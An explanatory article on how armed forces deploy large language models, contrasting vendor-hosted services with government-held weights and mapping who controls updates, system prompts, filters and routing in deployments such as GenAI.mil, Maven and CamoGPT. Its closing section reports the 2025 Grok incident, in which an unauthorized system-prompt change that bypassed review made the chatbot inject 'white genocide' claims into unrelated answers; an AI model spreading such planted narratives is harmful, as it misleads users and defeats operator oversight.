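# Vendor-hosted AI models and government-held model weights in defense

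## What is the difference between calling a vendor's model and holding its weights?

Armed forces use large language models, which are programs that read and write text, for work such as summarizing reports and analyzing intelligence. A military can send each question over a network to computers that the model's maker runs, or it can run a copy of the model on its own computers. The officer typing the question may see the same screen either way, but the two arrangements differ in who can change the model between questions and who can stop the service.

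In 2026 this became a public dispute in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon dismissed those limits as red herrings. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Part of the litigation depends on whether Anthropic can still access a model after the military has started using it.

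### Weights and inference

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026). Parameters are the weights plus a few related numbers. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the file would be about 350 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

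The file does nothing by itself. Someone has to load it onto specialized chips and run software that does arithmetic with it, a process called inference. The software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are short chunks of a few letters each, and then computes

P(next token | all the text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

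Ordinary inference does not change θ in the formula, so a copy that a technician loads in January still has the same weights in June unless somebody replaces the file. "All the text so far" usually includes more than the user's question, and anyone who can insert text before the question can change the answer without changing the weights.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an application or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

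### The layers around the weights

Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines one or more models with components such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. Most of what people call "the model" in a military deployment is a system in this sense.

Fine-tuning, the layer closest to the weights, is further training on a narrower set of data. A developer might fine-tune a model on radiology images, or train it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning either changes the weights or adds a small supplementary file that the server loads beside them. Anyone who receives a copy of the fine-tuned model therefore also receives its trained refusals, which remain until someone trains them away.

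The other layers sit outside the file. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every user's request and can rewrite in seconds. Filters scan the model's inputs and outputs, often with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. Monitoring software looks for problems over a longer period. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it added checks that run while the model works and can stop a conversation for review, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The system prompt, filters, classifiers and monitoring together make up the safety stack.

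Many services also have a router, which chooses which set of weights handles each request. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type and apparent difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. A customer who tests "GPT-5" may therefore be testing two sets of weights and a router. Afridi and colleagues conclude that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. This is a practical problem for buyers, because testing one component tells them little about a change in another.

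Finally, a model can use tools, such as search, databases and programs it can run. The code that connects a model to its tools is called scaffolding. A model with tools can act as an agent, which means it plans and carries out a series of steps with little human help.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a logistics officer wants a summary of forty pages of maintenance reports and a list of the parts to reorder.

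When an officer uses a vendor-hosted service, the officer's computer does almost none of the computing. A web page sends the text over the military's network, through an approved boundary, to the vendor, which processes it on its own computers. The vendor's software checks the officer's account, adds the system prompt before the request and runs the input filter. The router picks a model, and the vendor's chips run the inference. If the model needs current stock levels, the vendor's software queries the parts database, which may well be on a government machine, and adds the reply to the text. An output filter checks the draft answer, the vendor's server writes whatever log the contract allows, and the summary is sent back to the officer's screen.

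When a copy of the weights is on a government server, the officer's computer and the military network do the same work as before, but the request goes to a machine that the government controls. A technician has already copied the weights file onto it and installed software to run the file. Any further step, such as a system prompt or a filter, exists only if the government or its contractor has built it. Government chips run the inference, and the log stays on a government disk. The vendor's computers take no part, and the vendor does not learn that the officer asked anything. The vendor influences the answer only through whatever tendencies its training left in the weights, θ.

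In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes the same tradeoff from the perspective of a company deciding whether to release a model. Hosted access lets the provider monitor use, cut off a customer and withdraw the model, but it may expose the customer's prompts to the provider. Downloaded weights let the holder audit and adapt the model locally. They also let the holder modify the safeguards, and no one can recall the copies.

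### Impact Levels and air gaps

The Pentagon does not let its staff send such requests to any server they like. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which assesses cloud services for the department, sorts them by the sensitivity of the data they may handle. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), its security guide for cloud companies, sets out four Impact Levels (IL):

- IL2 covers public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity. Users connect over the internet, and ordinary commercial customers may share the same cloud.
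- IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is material that the law or government policy requires agencies to protect although it is not secret. Most military users connect through NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network.
- IL5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, along with unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's separate network for Secret material, or through other approved circuits.

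For anything above Secret, DISA refers users to cloud services that the intelligence community offers.

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals. DISA first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization, which covers only that service, not the company that provides it. Then an official in the organization that wants to use the service accepts the risk for the organization's data and grants an authority to operate. If one company runs its application on a second company's servers in a third company's data center, the requirements apply to all three. Cloud companies advertise their authorizations. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for instance, lists an IL5 authorization for the company's cloud.

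DISA applies the guide regardless of who owns or operates the environment, so a buyer cannot tell from an Impact Level such as IL5 or IL6 who holds the weights or who may replace them.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet. The IL6 rules come close to requiring this. The whole infrastructure must be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems, although DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. An air gap stops a vendor from reaching a model over the internet, but the vendor may still have access through cleared employees who work inside the network. An air gap also does not screen files that people carry across it.

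### Four arrangements and four powers

Between the two routes above lie some in-between cases, and they matter a good deal in practice. Four arrangements cover most of the ground.

In a vendor-run service in an accredited cloud, the vendor runs its own model on servers that it operates and that the government has approved for a given Impact Level. To the user, the service is close to the commercial product.

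An enclave deployment places a closed model inside a government-accredited cloud, and the vendor may keep access to it. OpenAI announced a deal of this kind with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, on February 28, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which OpenAI runs the safety stack, updates the classifiers and keeps cleared staff involved. OpenAI ruled out placing models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field.

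Other enclave deployments keep the vendor out. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that after deployment it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it, Axios reported. Commercial clouds have a similar design. In Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, each maker's models run in a dedicated account that the maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also offers Bedrock in its government regions and tells customers there that they have no infrastructure to manage. So one company can make the model, another can run it, and a third organization can use it.

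With open weights run by the government, an agency or its contractor downloads the file and does the rest.

These arrangements differ in who holds the weights, runs the server, controls the safety stack, and approves updates. Holding the weights here means holding the copy that serves the users, since the maker of a closed model always keeps its own. The table lists who usually has each power, though a contract can assign any of them differently.

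| Arrangement | Custody of the running copy | Operation of the server | Control of the safety stack | Approval of updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor-run service in an accredited cloud | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, unless the customer has negotiated a say |
| Enclave deployment with vendor access | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor, wholly or in large part | Depends on the contract |
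| Enclave deployment without vendor access | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or government, after delivery | Government and cloud company |
| Open weights run by the government | Government or its contractor | Government or its contractor | Government | Government |

The powers are most clearly split between parties in the enclaves. Under its agreement, OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety stack, no matter who owns the building that houses the chips. Both the government and the cloud provider must approve an update to Anthropic's model, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), a secondhand summary of a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. If that summary is right, either of them can block an update that Anthropic writes.

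A model's maker can have no access to the server that runs the model and still see some of the data that passes through it. According to AWS documentation, customers using certain models on Bedrock must accept a setting under which Amazon retains their data and may share it with the model's maker. Military contracts may or may not use that setting, but a buyer should ask about data and control separately.

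Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, divide control differently. They list six kinds that a state should keep: control over policy, routing, versions, constraints, audit and final action. Their version control corresponds to approval of updates, and their constraints overlap with the safety stack. They deliberately leave out custody of the weights. They argue that a state can rent every model it uses and stay in charge, provided that it owns the software that routes requests, logs them and holds back any action until a person approves it. The argument is conceptual, and they report no test of it. It also depends heavily on models being replaceable. If a vendor withdraws a rented model, the state needs another one that is ready to take its requests and good enough for the job.

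### Aliases and snapshots

Approval of updates matters because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the vendor currently chooses. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" is an extreme case. The company moved it to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and it advises customers to build their products on other models. A program that called "chat-latest" throughout that summer and fall would have switched models several times without any change to its code.

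Aliases can also lag behind the newest snapshot. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the alias gpt-4o had still not been updated to a snapshot released six months earlier. The same thread quotes OpenAI's promise, in its documentation, that a pinned model (a snapshot the customer requests by name) will not change in ways that affect its outputs. A version-pinning clause in a contract goes further by keeping users on one named version until the customer agrees to move.

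Pinning a hosted snapshot has two limits. One is that the vendor can retire it. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer quotes a notice from OpenAI to customers that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 will shut down on December 10, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defines "shut down" to mean that customers can no longer access the model.

The other limit is that the software around the weights can change while the model's name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its service encoded images for them, without renaming either model. The fix improved results, but OpenAI still advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI broke no promise, because these were undated names rather than dated snapshots. But a customer who tested the models on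 September 23 had tested a slightly different system from the one running on September 26.

A weights file on a government server is a fixed copy that no vendor can retire. If the government also freezes the software around it, the whole system stays as it was on the day of testing, including its bugs. A fix like the one of September 25 reaches the government's copy only when somebody brings it in and installs it.

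## Which arrangements do armed forces use today?

Most American military personnel who use a language model at work use a closed commercial model on an unclassified network. Smaller groups use closed models on classified networks, and a few teams run models themselves on government computers. Sorting these deployments into the four arrangements takes some guesswork because governments usually announce whose model they have bought and how sensitive the data may be, but often don't say who operates the servers.

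### GenAI.mil

The largest American deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened on December 9, 2025 for service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with only Google's Gemini for Government. According to the War Department (2025), every tool on the portal is certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have since adopted the portal as their preferred AI system for general use, according to Harper (2026).

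Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. It also draws on Google Search to reduce invented answers. The same question may therefore get different answers on different days because a web page changed, even if Google has not changed the weights, system prompt or filters.

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added two competitors to Gemini on its enterprise generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling, shared projects and customized assistants for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics. Grok for Government, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is listed on the portal as Starshield AI. Both products have IL5 accreditation. When the portal opened, officials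 also promised Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

The portal's products differ from the public versions. Lopez describes the department's Gemini as a special version in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT. Test scores and release notes for the consumer products may therefore not apply to the military ones. According to the Department of War, Grok for Government has Auto, Fast and Expert modes. The Auto mode presumably uses some kind of router, which complicates testing further.

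The number of users has grown quickly, but the official counts are not fully consistent. The War Department gave a total of more than 1.3 million in May 2026, and by August 31 the figure was more than 1.7 million, out of over 3 million personnel. On September 22, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, again gave 1.7 million and estimated that about half a million of these people used generative AI nearly every day, as Harper reported. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, which came from a top defense official. Weekly users cannot outnumber total users, so Mazol's total was probably out of date. The half million daily users are a more useful measure of how much the military depends on the portal, even as a rough estimate.

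It is less clear what those users can do with the models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil". Without an API, a person has to start each piece of work on a web page. The official could not build agents or use the portal's models inside an email inbox, and said 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems.

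That account is hard to reconcile with the War Department's claim in May that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents through GenAI.mil. The department may count any saved assistant with its own instructions as an agent, while the official meant software that can act in other systems. Permissions may also vary between offices. The official spoke anonymously and from personal experience, so the remark is weak evidence about the whole portal. Still, it suggests that the agent count is a poor measure of how much access the models have to other military systems.

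All three products fit best in the first arrangement, a vendor-run service in an accredited cloud. This is a fairly safe guess for Gemini, since Google has its own cloud with IL5 authorization, but less safe for the other two. When the Pentagon announced Grok, it gave the accreditation and features but did not say who operates the servers. Starshield AI might run the model itself, or a cloud company might run it for Starshield AI, which would make it an enclave deployment. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT Mil.

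### Claude, Maven and the classified networks

Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, a defense software company, hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software, turned large amounts of material into readable intelligence, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

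Anthropic says it had no access to the model after deployment. If so, this was an enclave deployment without vendor access, with Palantir as the intermediary between Anthropic and the military.

CamoGPT, an Army chat tool, was handling classified data on SIPRNet by August 2025. Scientific American overlooked it when describing Claude as the only large language model publicly known to be working on classified networks until early 2026. CamoGPT may have drawn less attention because the Army ran it on open-weight models.

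Claude was one of the tools in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that many targeting operations use. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to speed up the use of AI in battlefield intelligence. Google, the main industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Maven combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and US forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Harper reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use the system.

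Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid for Maven's development but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Wei and Shu argue that a state can safely rent its models if it owns the software that routes requests and holds back actions. With Maven, the military rents that software too. Palantir may not decide which model answers a given request, since the contract could reserve that decision for the government. But replacing the language model would leave the military just as dependent on Palantir.

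Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok, after the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10, 2026 that the Maven work had moved to them months earlier, as Vincent reported. Michael did not explain who operates the new models. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 lets the company keep control of the safety stack in its classified deployment. OpenAI has a continuing role in Maven's ChatGPT if that agreement covers it, but might have none if Palantir hosts the model as it hosted Claude. The same uncertainty applies to Maven's Grok, about which even less information is available.

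Vincent notes that the Pentagon's workspaces differ in supplier, deployment method and security level. "ChatGPT" may therefore refer to one arrangement on GenAI.mil and a quite different one in Maven.

### The eight companies cleared in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more commercial AI on its classified networks. It first named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 (IL6), the highest level on DISA's published scale, and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

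These agreements are poor evidence of working deployments. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no prices or dates for when users would get the models. In late September, Mazol was still describing the department's plans to spread frontier models across the Secret network, the Top Secret network and special access programs (which have extra restrictions on who may know about them). Some classified systems, including Maven, already had such models by then, so Mazol was presumably describing a broader rollout.

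Congress has had trouble learning more. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had not released meaningful information about contractual limits on the tools or told Congress and the public how the military uses them. Warren is a critic of the administration, and the letter partly argues against its policies, but the Pentagon's own announcement supports the complaint about disclosure. It lists companies and security levels without identifying the models the companies will supply or who will run them.

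At least one agency was also reportedly using a model from outside the list. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work.

The eight companies do different jobs. Michael sorted the suppliers into open-source, proprietary model and infrastructure companies, and gave Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as examples of infrastructure. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI, were part of the arrangement before Nvidia, Microsoft, Reflection and Amazon signed.

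Nvidia and Reflection are the most likely members of Michael's open-source group. Nvidia is best known for AI chips but also publishes open-weight models. TechSpot reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open source improves safety and security. Reflection is an Nvidia-backed startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. It had not yet released a model when it reached its agreement with the Pentagon. Three weeks later, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the company still had no public frontier open-weight model and planned to release one later in the year.

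In May the Pentagon approved Reflection as a supplier of open weights, although the company had none available to download. The military may have received an unpublished model, but a model that only selected customers can get is closed in practice, even if its maker intends to release it later. Reflection's plans for other government customers may resemble its separate deal with the Department of Energy, under which it will supply models that the department can customize for its own data and will use the department's computers.

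An Army team had already been running open models for two years when Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", though it may be new for the Pentagon's central technology office. A single company can also make both open and proprietary models. Google keeps Gemini closed but made one of the open models that the Army team used.

Even a definite list of open-weight suppliers would not show which arrangement the military has chosen, because a company can publish a model's weights and also run the model as a service. A military that uses the service depends on the company's servers, filters and updates, as it would with a closed model, but it can leave more easily because it can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

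### Copies on government computers

The best-documented case of a closed model on a government machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. This account comes from Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij excerpted online.

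The laboratory installed o3 on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and moved the machine to a classified network later that year. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it. Their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages and protecting against biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). One person involved told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start, and after a year the laboratories reported that use had increased.

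This is a Department of Energy deployment, and its users are scientists rather than troops. It also fits none of the four arrangements exactly. The model is closed, as in an enclave, but it runs on a government supercomputer, as it would with open weights. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the government.

Custody of the weights is clear here. Los Alamos describes its relationship with OpenAI as a partnership, but its announcement does not specify who approves new versions, who controls the safety stack, or whether OpenAI staff work on the machine. The laboratory could therefore hold the weights and still depend on OpenAI for updates, safety controls and operation.

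The Army began developing CamoGPT in the fall of 2023, and the first users got it in the spring of 2024. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and worked on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet, with no connection to the internet, according to Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told Comanse that the team hosted published models from Meta, Google and Mistral, a French company, and trained none itself.

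The team had eight members: three active-duty service members, four contracted software developers and a contracted technical lead. A small group can evidently host open models for tens of thousands of people. But the number of users doesn't measure how well the models worked, and Doyle saw room for improvement. The team wanted an Army-specific model that would better handle the service's acronyms and doctrine.

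The Army kept CamoGPT after GenAI.mil arrived, but in a smaller role. According to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026), an Army spokesperson said in January 2026 that it was returning to research and development, including tests of AI agents. Thousands of people still used it daily. For general use, the Army had opened the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace in 2025, which offered more than 23 approved models from industry. The spokesperson did not say where those models run, and they could easily include both open-weight models on Army servers and closed models in a vendor's cloud.

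The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. More than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was wasting money building something they already sold. The Air Force shut it down on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened.

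The Air Force never disclosed which models its NIPRGPT chat tool used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tool relied on customized versions of publicly available models, reportedly including Gemini and Claude, which are both closed. The Air Force may have built the web page and the software behind it while sending at least some requests to models that their makers or a cloud company ran, so the tool's government branding does not prove that the government held the weights. In September 2026, Mazol came close to counting NIPRGPT as a government-run model, describing the department's earlier tools as homebrew, bespoke models from the Air Force laboratory and elsewhere.

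Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. NIPRGPT alone had passed that number by the fall of 2024. Mazol may have meant regular users, but then the figure isn't comparable to GenAI.mil's 1.7 million, which counts everyone who has ever tried the portal. The NIPRGPT figure of 700,000 is a better baseline, and by that measure use has more than doubled rather than grown about twentyfold.

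The shutdown also shows a limit of government-run systems. A vendor cannot retire a model stored on a government server, but the government can turn the server off, which is about as disruptive for people who use the system every day. DefenseScoop reported that NIPRGPT's users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and that the Air Force gave them no tool for moving their files and workflows to GenAI.mil.

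Other services have chosen differently. The Marine Corps is moving from its older tools to GenAI.mil, while the Coast Guard is improving its own platform, Ask Hamilton, and also using GenAI.mil. Toh and Mullins write that the US military is mostly renting access to AI. Their article is an opinion piece arguing for more government capacity, but the user numbers and what happened to these two tools support their claim about renting.

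A shortage of computing power could push some of this work back toward smaller models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that neither the department nor industry has enough capacity, and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job, Harper reported. Many open models are small enough for one agency to run on its own machines. But Stanley did not mention open weights, and vendors also sell small models.

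### NATO and Britain

NATO has bought an arrangement between a commercial cloud and a government-run copy. In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multimillion-dollar contract with the NATO Communication and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's computer networks. The agency chose the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of Russia's war. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the system will handle classified work and includes Gemini.

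Because the system is air-gapped, a copy of Gemini's weights must be on the premises. Microsoft set up a similar air-gapped GPT-4 service in 2024, but Gemini is part of a cloud product that Google also sells to other governments. According to Google Cloud, the product is authorized at IL6 and Top Secret in the United States.

Google promises in its press release that the agency will keep direct control of its data and that the data will stay within NATO's territory, but it does not promise the agency control of the model. Google writes the cloud software and makes Gemini, so new versions of both must come from Google even if somebody carries them in by hand. The release does not make clear whether NATO staff, Google employees or a contractor will operate the machines day to day. According to Breaking Defense, a local partner firm often runs sovereign clouds, which keep a government's data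 and operations under national control.

Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a similar sovereign cloud contract with Google a few months before NATO did, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*. Such a contract gives a military somewhere to run a model, but it does not show that British forces are running Gemini there, or who would control the model if they were.

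Militaries get Google's models in three different ways. Google supplies Gemini to GenAI.mil from an accredited cloud, and it has sold NATO an air-gapped system that includes Gemini. CamoGPT has also run Google's open models without Google's involvement. An outsider who knows only that a military "uses Google's AI" can therefore infer almost nothing about who can change the model.

Government-run open models are also probably more common than the public cases suggest, in the United States and elsewhere. Large vendors usually announce their contracts because they want the publicity, but a military unit can download an open-weight model without a contract, and its maker may never find out. TechSpot notes that Chinese companies have aggressively distributed open models around the world. Any armed force with suitable computers can run them, and there may be no public record if it doesn't disclose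 this.

The table places each deployment in the arrangement that the evidence fits best.

| Arrangement | Deployment | Security level | Dates and scale | Who operates the servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor-run service in an accredited cloud (probable) | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Gemini since December 2025, the others since August 31, 2026; at least 1.7 million users | Probably Google for Gemini; unclear for the others |
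| Enclave with vendor access | OpenAI's deployment under its February 2026 agreement | Classified | Agreement announced February 28, 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI runs the safety stack |
| Enclave without vendor access | Claude, through Palantir | Classified | From late 2024 until its removal in 2026 | Palantir hosted the model; Anthropic says it had no access |
| Enclave, vendor access unclear | ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Classified | In use by September 2026; Maven has more than 100,000 users | Unclear |
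| Enclave, vendor access unclear | Gemini in NATO's air-gapped cloud | Classified | Contract announced November 2025 | Unclear; the NATO agency controls the data |
| Arrangement unclear | Products from the eight companies cleared in May 2026 | IL6 and "IL7" | Agreements announced May 1, 2026; some contracts then unfinished | Unclear |
| Closed weights on a government computer | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Classified | Installed in 2025; three laboratories share it | Los Alamos, under a contractor's management |
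| Open weights run by the government | CamoGPT | NIPRNet and SIPRNet | Since spring 2024; 75,000 users in August 2025; now a research tool | An Army team with contractors |
| Government-built tool, source of models undisclosed | NIPRGPT | Unclassified | June 2024 to December 31, 2025; about 700,000 users | The Air Force ran the tool; unclear who ran the models |

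## Who can change how a deployed model behaves?

A model's maker controls its training, and whoever runs the server controls most of what surrounds the model. Together they can change what a military user gets in seven ways: retraining, fine-tuning, the system prompt, filters, routing, tools and the terms of the contract. The quickest changes tend to be the hardest to notice. A company can rewrite a system prompt in seconds, changing nothing the user can see except the model's responses, while retraining produces a new file that somebody has to install.

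### Changes to the weights

Only the maker of a closed model can retrain it to produce new weights, because nobody else has the training data or the code. Who decides to install those weights depends on the arrangement. A customer of a vendor-run service who has not pinned a version may learn of new weights only from a release note or from changed answers. If the model runs in an enclave that the vendor cannot enter, somebody else has to accept the new weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it. A government that runs open weights keeps its current version until its own staff install another.

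The maker of a closed model usually does the fine-tuning too, but the customer can influence it. In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these agreements, which the outlet obtained through a public records lawsuit. The agreements also let the companies receive test datasets built around military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore ask for different behavior and supply data to measure it, but only the company sees what else went into the training.

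### Changes to the software and the contract

Whoever hosts a model normally writes its system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes this about the open-weight models of Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not disclose the system prompts of their leading models. A military contract may give the customer a copy of the system prompt. Without a copy, the customer cannot compare the current prompt with earlier versions.

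A vendor can also make a filter stricter or looser without telling users. Users may notice more refused requests, but they often cannot tell whether the filter or the model refused them.

Routing is even harder to observe. A vendor could save computing power by sending more requests to a model that uses less of it, and users would get somewhat weaker answers under the same product name. The customer could catch this if the logs recorded which version answered each request.

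Changes to tools are more visible. Vincent reported that Pentagon officials announced ChatGPT Mil with a core set of functions and "additional features sequenced over time". Users will see new features when they arrive, but they probably won't see a change in how a search tool ranks documents, which can alter an answer as much as a new prompt does. Under every arrangement, the government can refuse to connect a tool to government databases.

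Contract terms change what users are allowed to do with a model, regardless of its capabilities. Notebookcheck quotes a Pentagon policy that requires models to be free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military work and rules out models with ideological "tuning". A new contract can quickly remove a usage limit, but removing tuning requires someone to change the weights.

The company that sells access to a model may also set different terms from the company that made it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's terms still barred military use in 2023, but the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had different policies.

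The table shows who usually controls each way of changing a deployed model's behavior. Few enclave contracts are public, so the two enclave columns are partly inferred from how the deployments work.

| Lever | Vendor-run service in an accredited cloud | Enclave with vendor access | Enclave without vendor access | Open weights run by the government | Would the military see a change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
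| Retraining | Vendor | Vendor trains; the contract determines who approves | Vendor trains; cloud company and government approve | Maker trains; government chooses whether to install | Yes, if it must approve the new file; otherwise perhaps only through testing |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, before delivery | Government | As for retraining |
| System prompt | Vendor; users may add instructions | Vendor, perhaps with the government | Cloud company, software contractor or government | Government | Not when the vendor edits it, unless the contract requires notice |
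| Filters and classifiers | Vendor | Vendor, wholly or in large part | Cloud company or government | Government | Often only as more or fewer blocked requests |
| Routing | Vendor | Vendor or cloud company | Cloud company, software contractor or government | Government | Rarely, unless logs name the version that answered |
| Tools | Vendor; government controls access to its own data | Vendor and government | Software contractor and government | Government | New tools, yes; changes inside a tool, often not |
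| Contract terms | Vendor and government | Vendor and government | Vendor, intermediary and government | Maker sets the license | Contracting officials would; ordinary users might not |

### Grok in May and July 2025

Two public failures of xAI's chatbot Grok show how much a few lines of instructions can change a model's behavior. Both involved the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network.

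At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the person responsible had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had already blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change in February.

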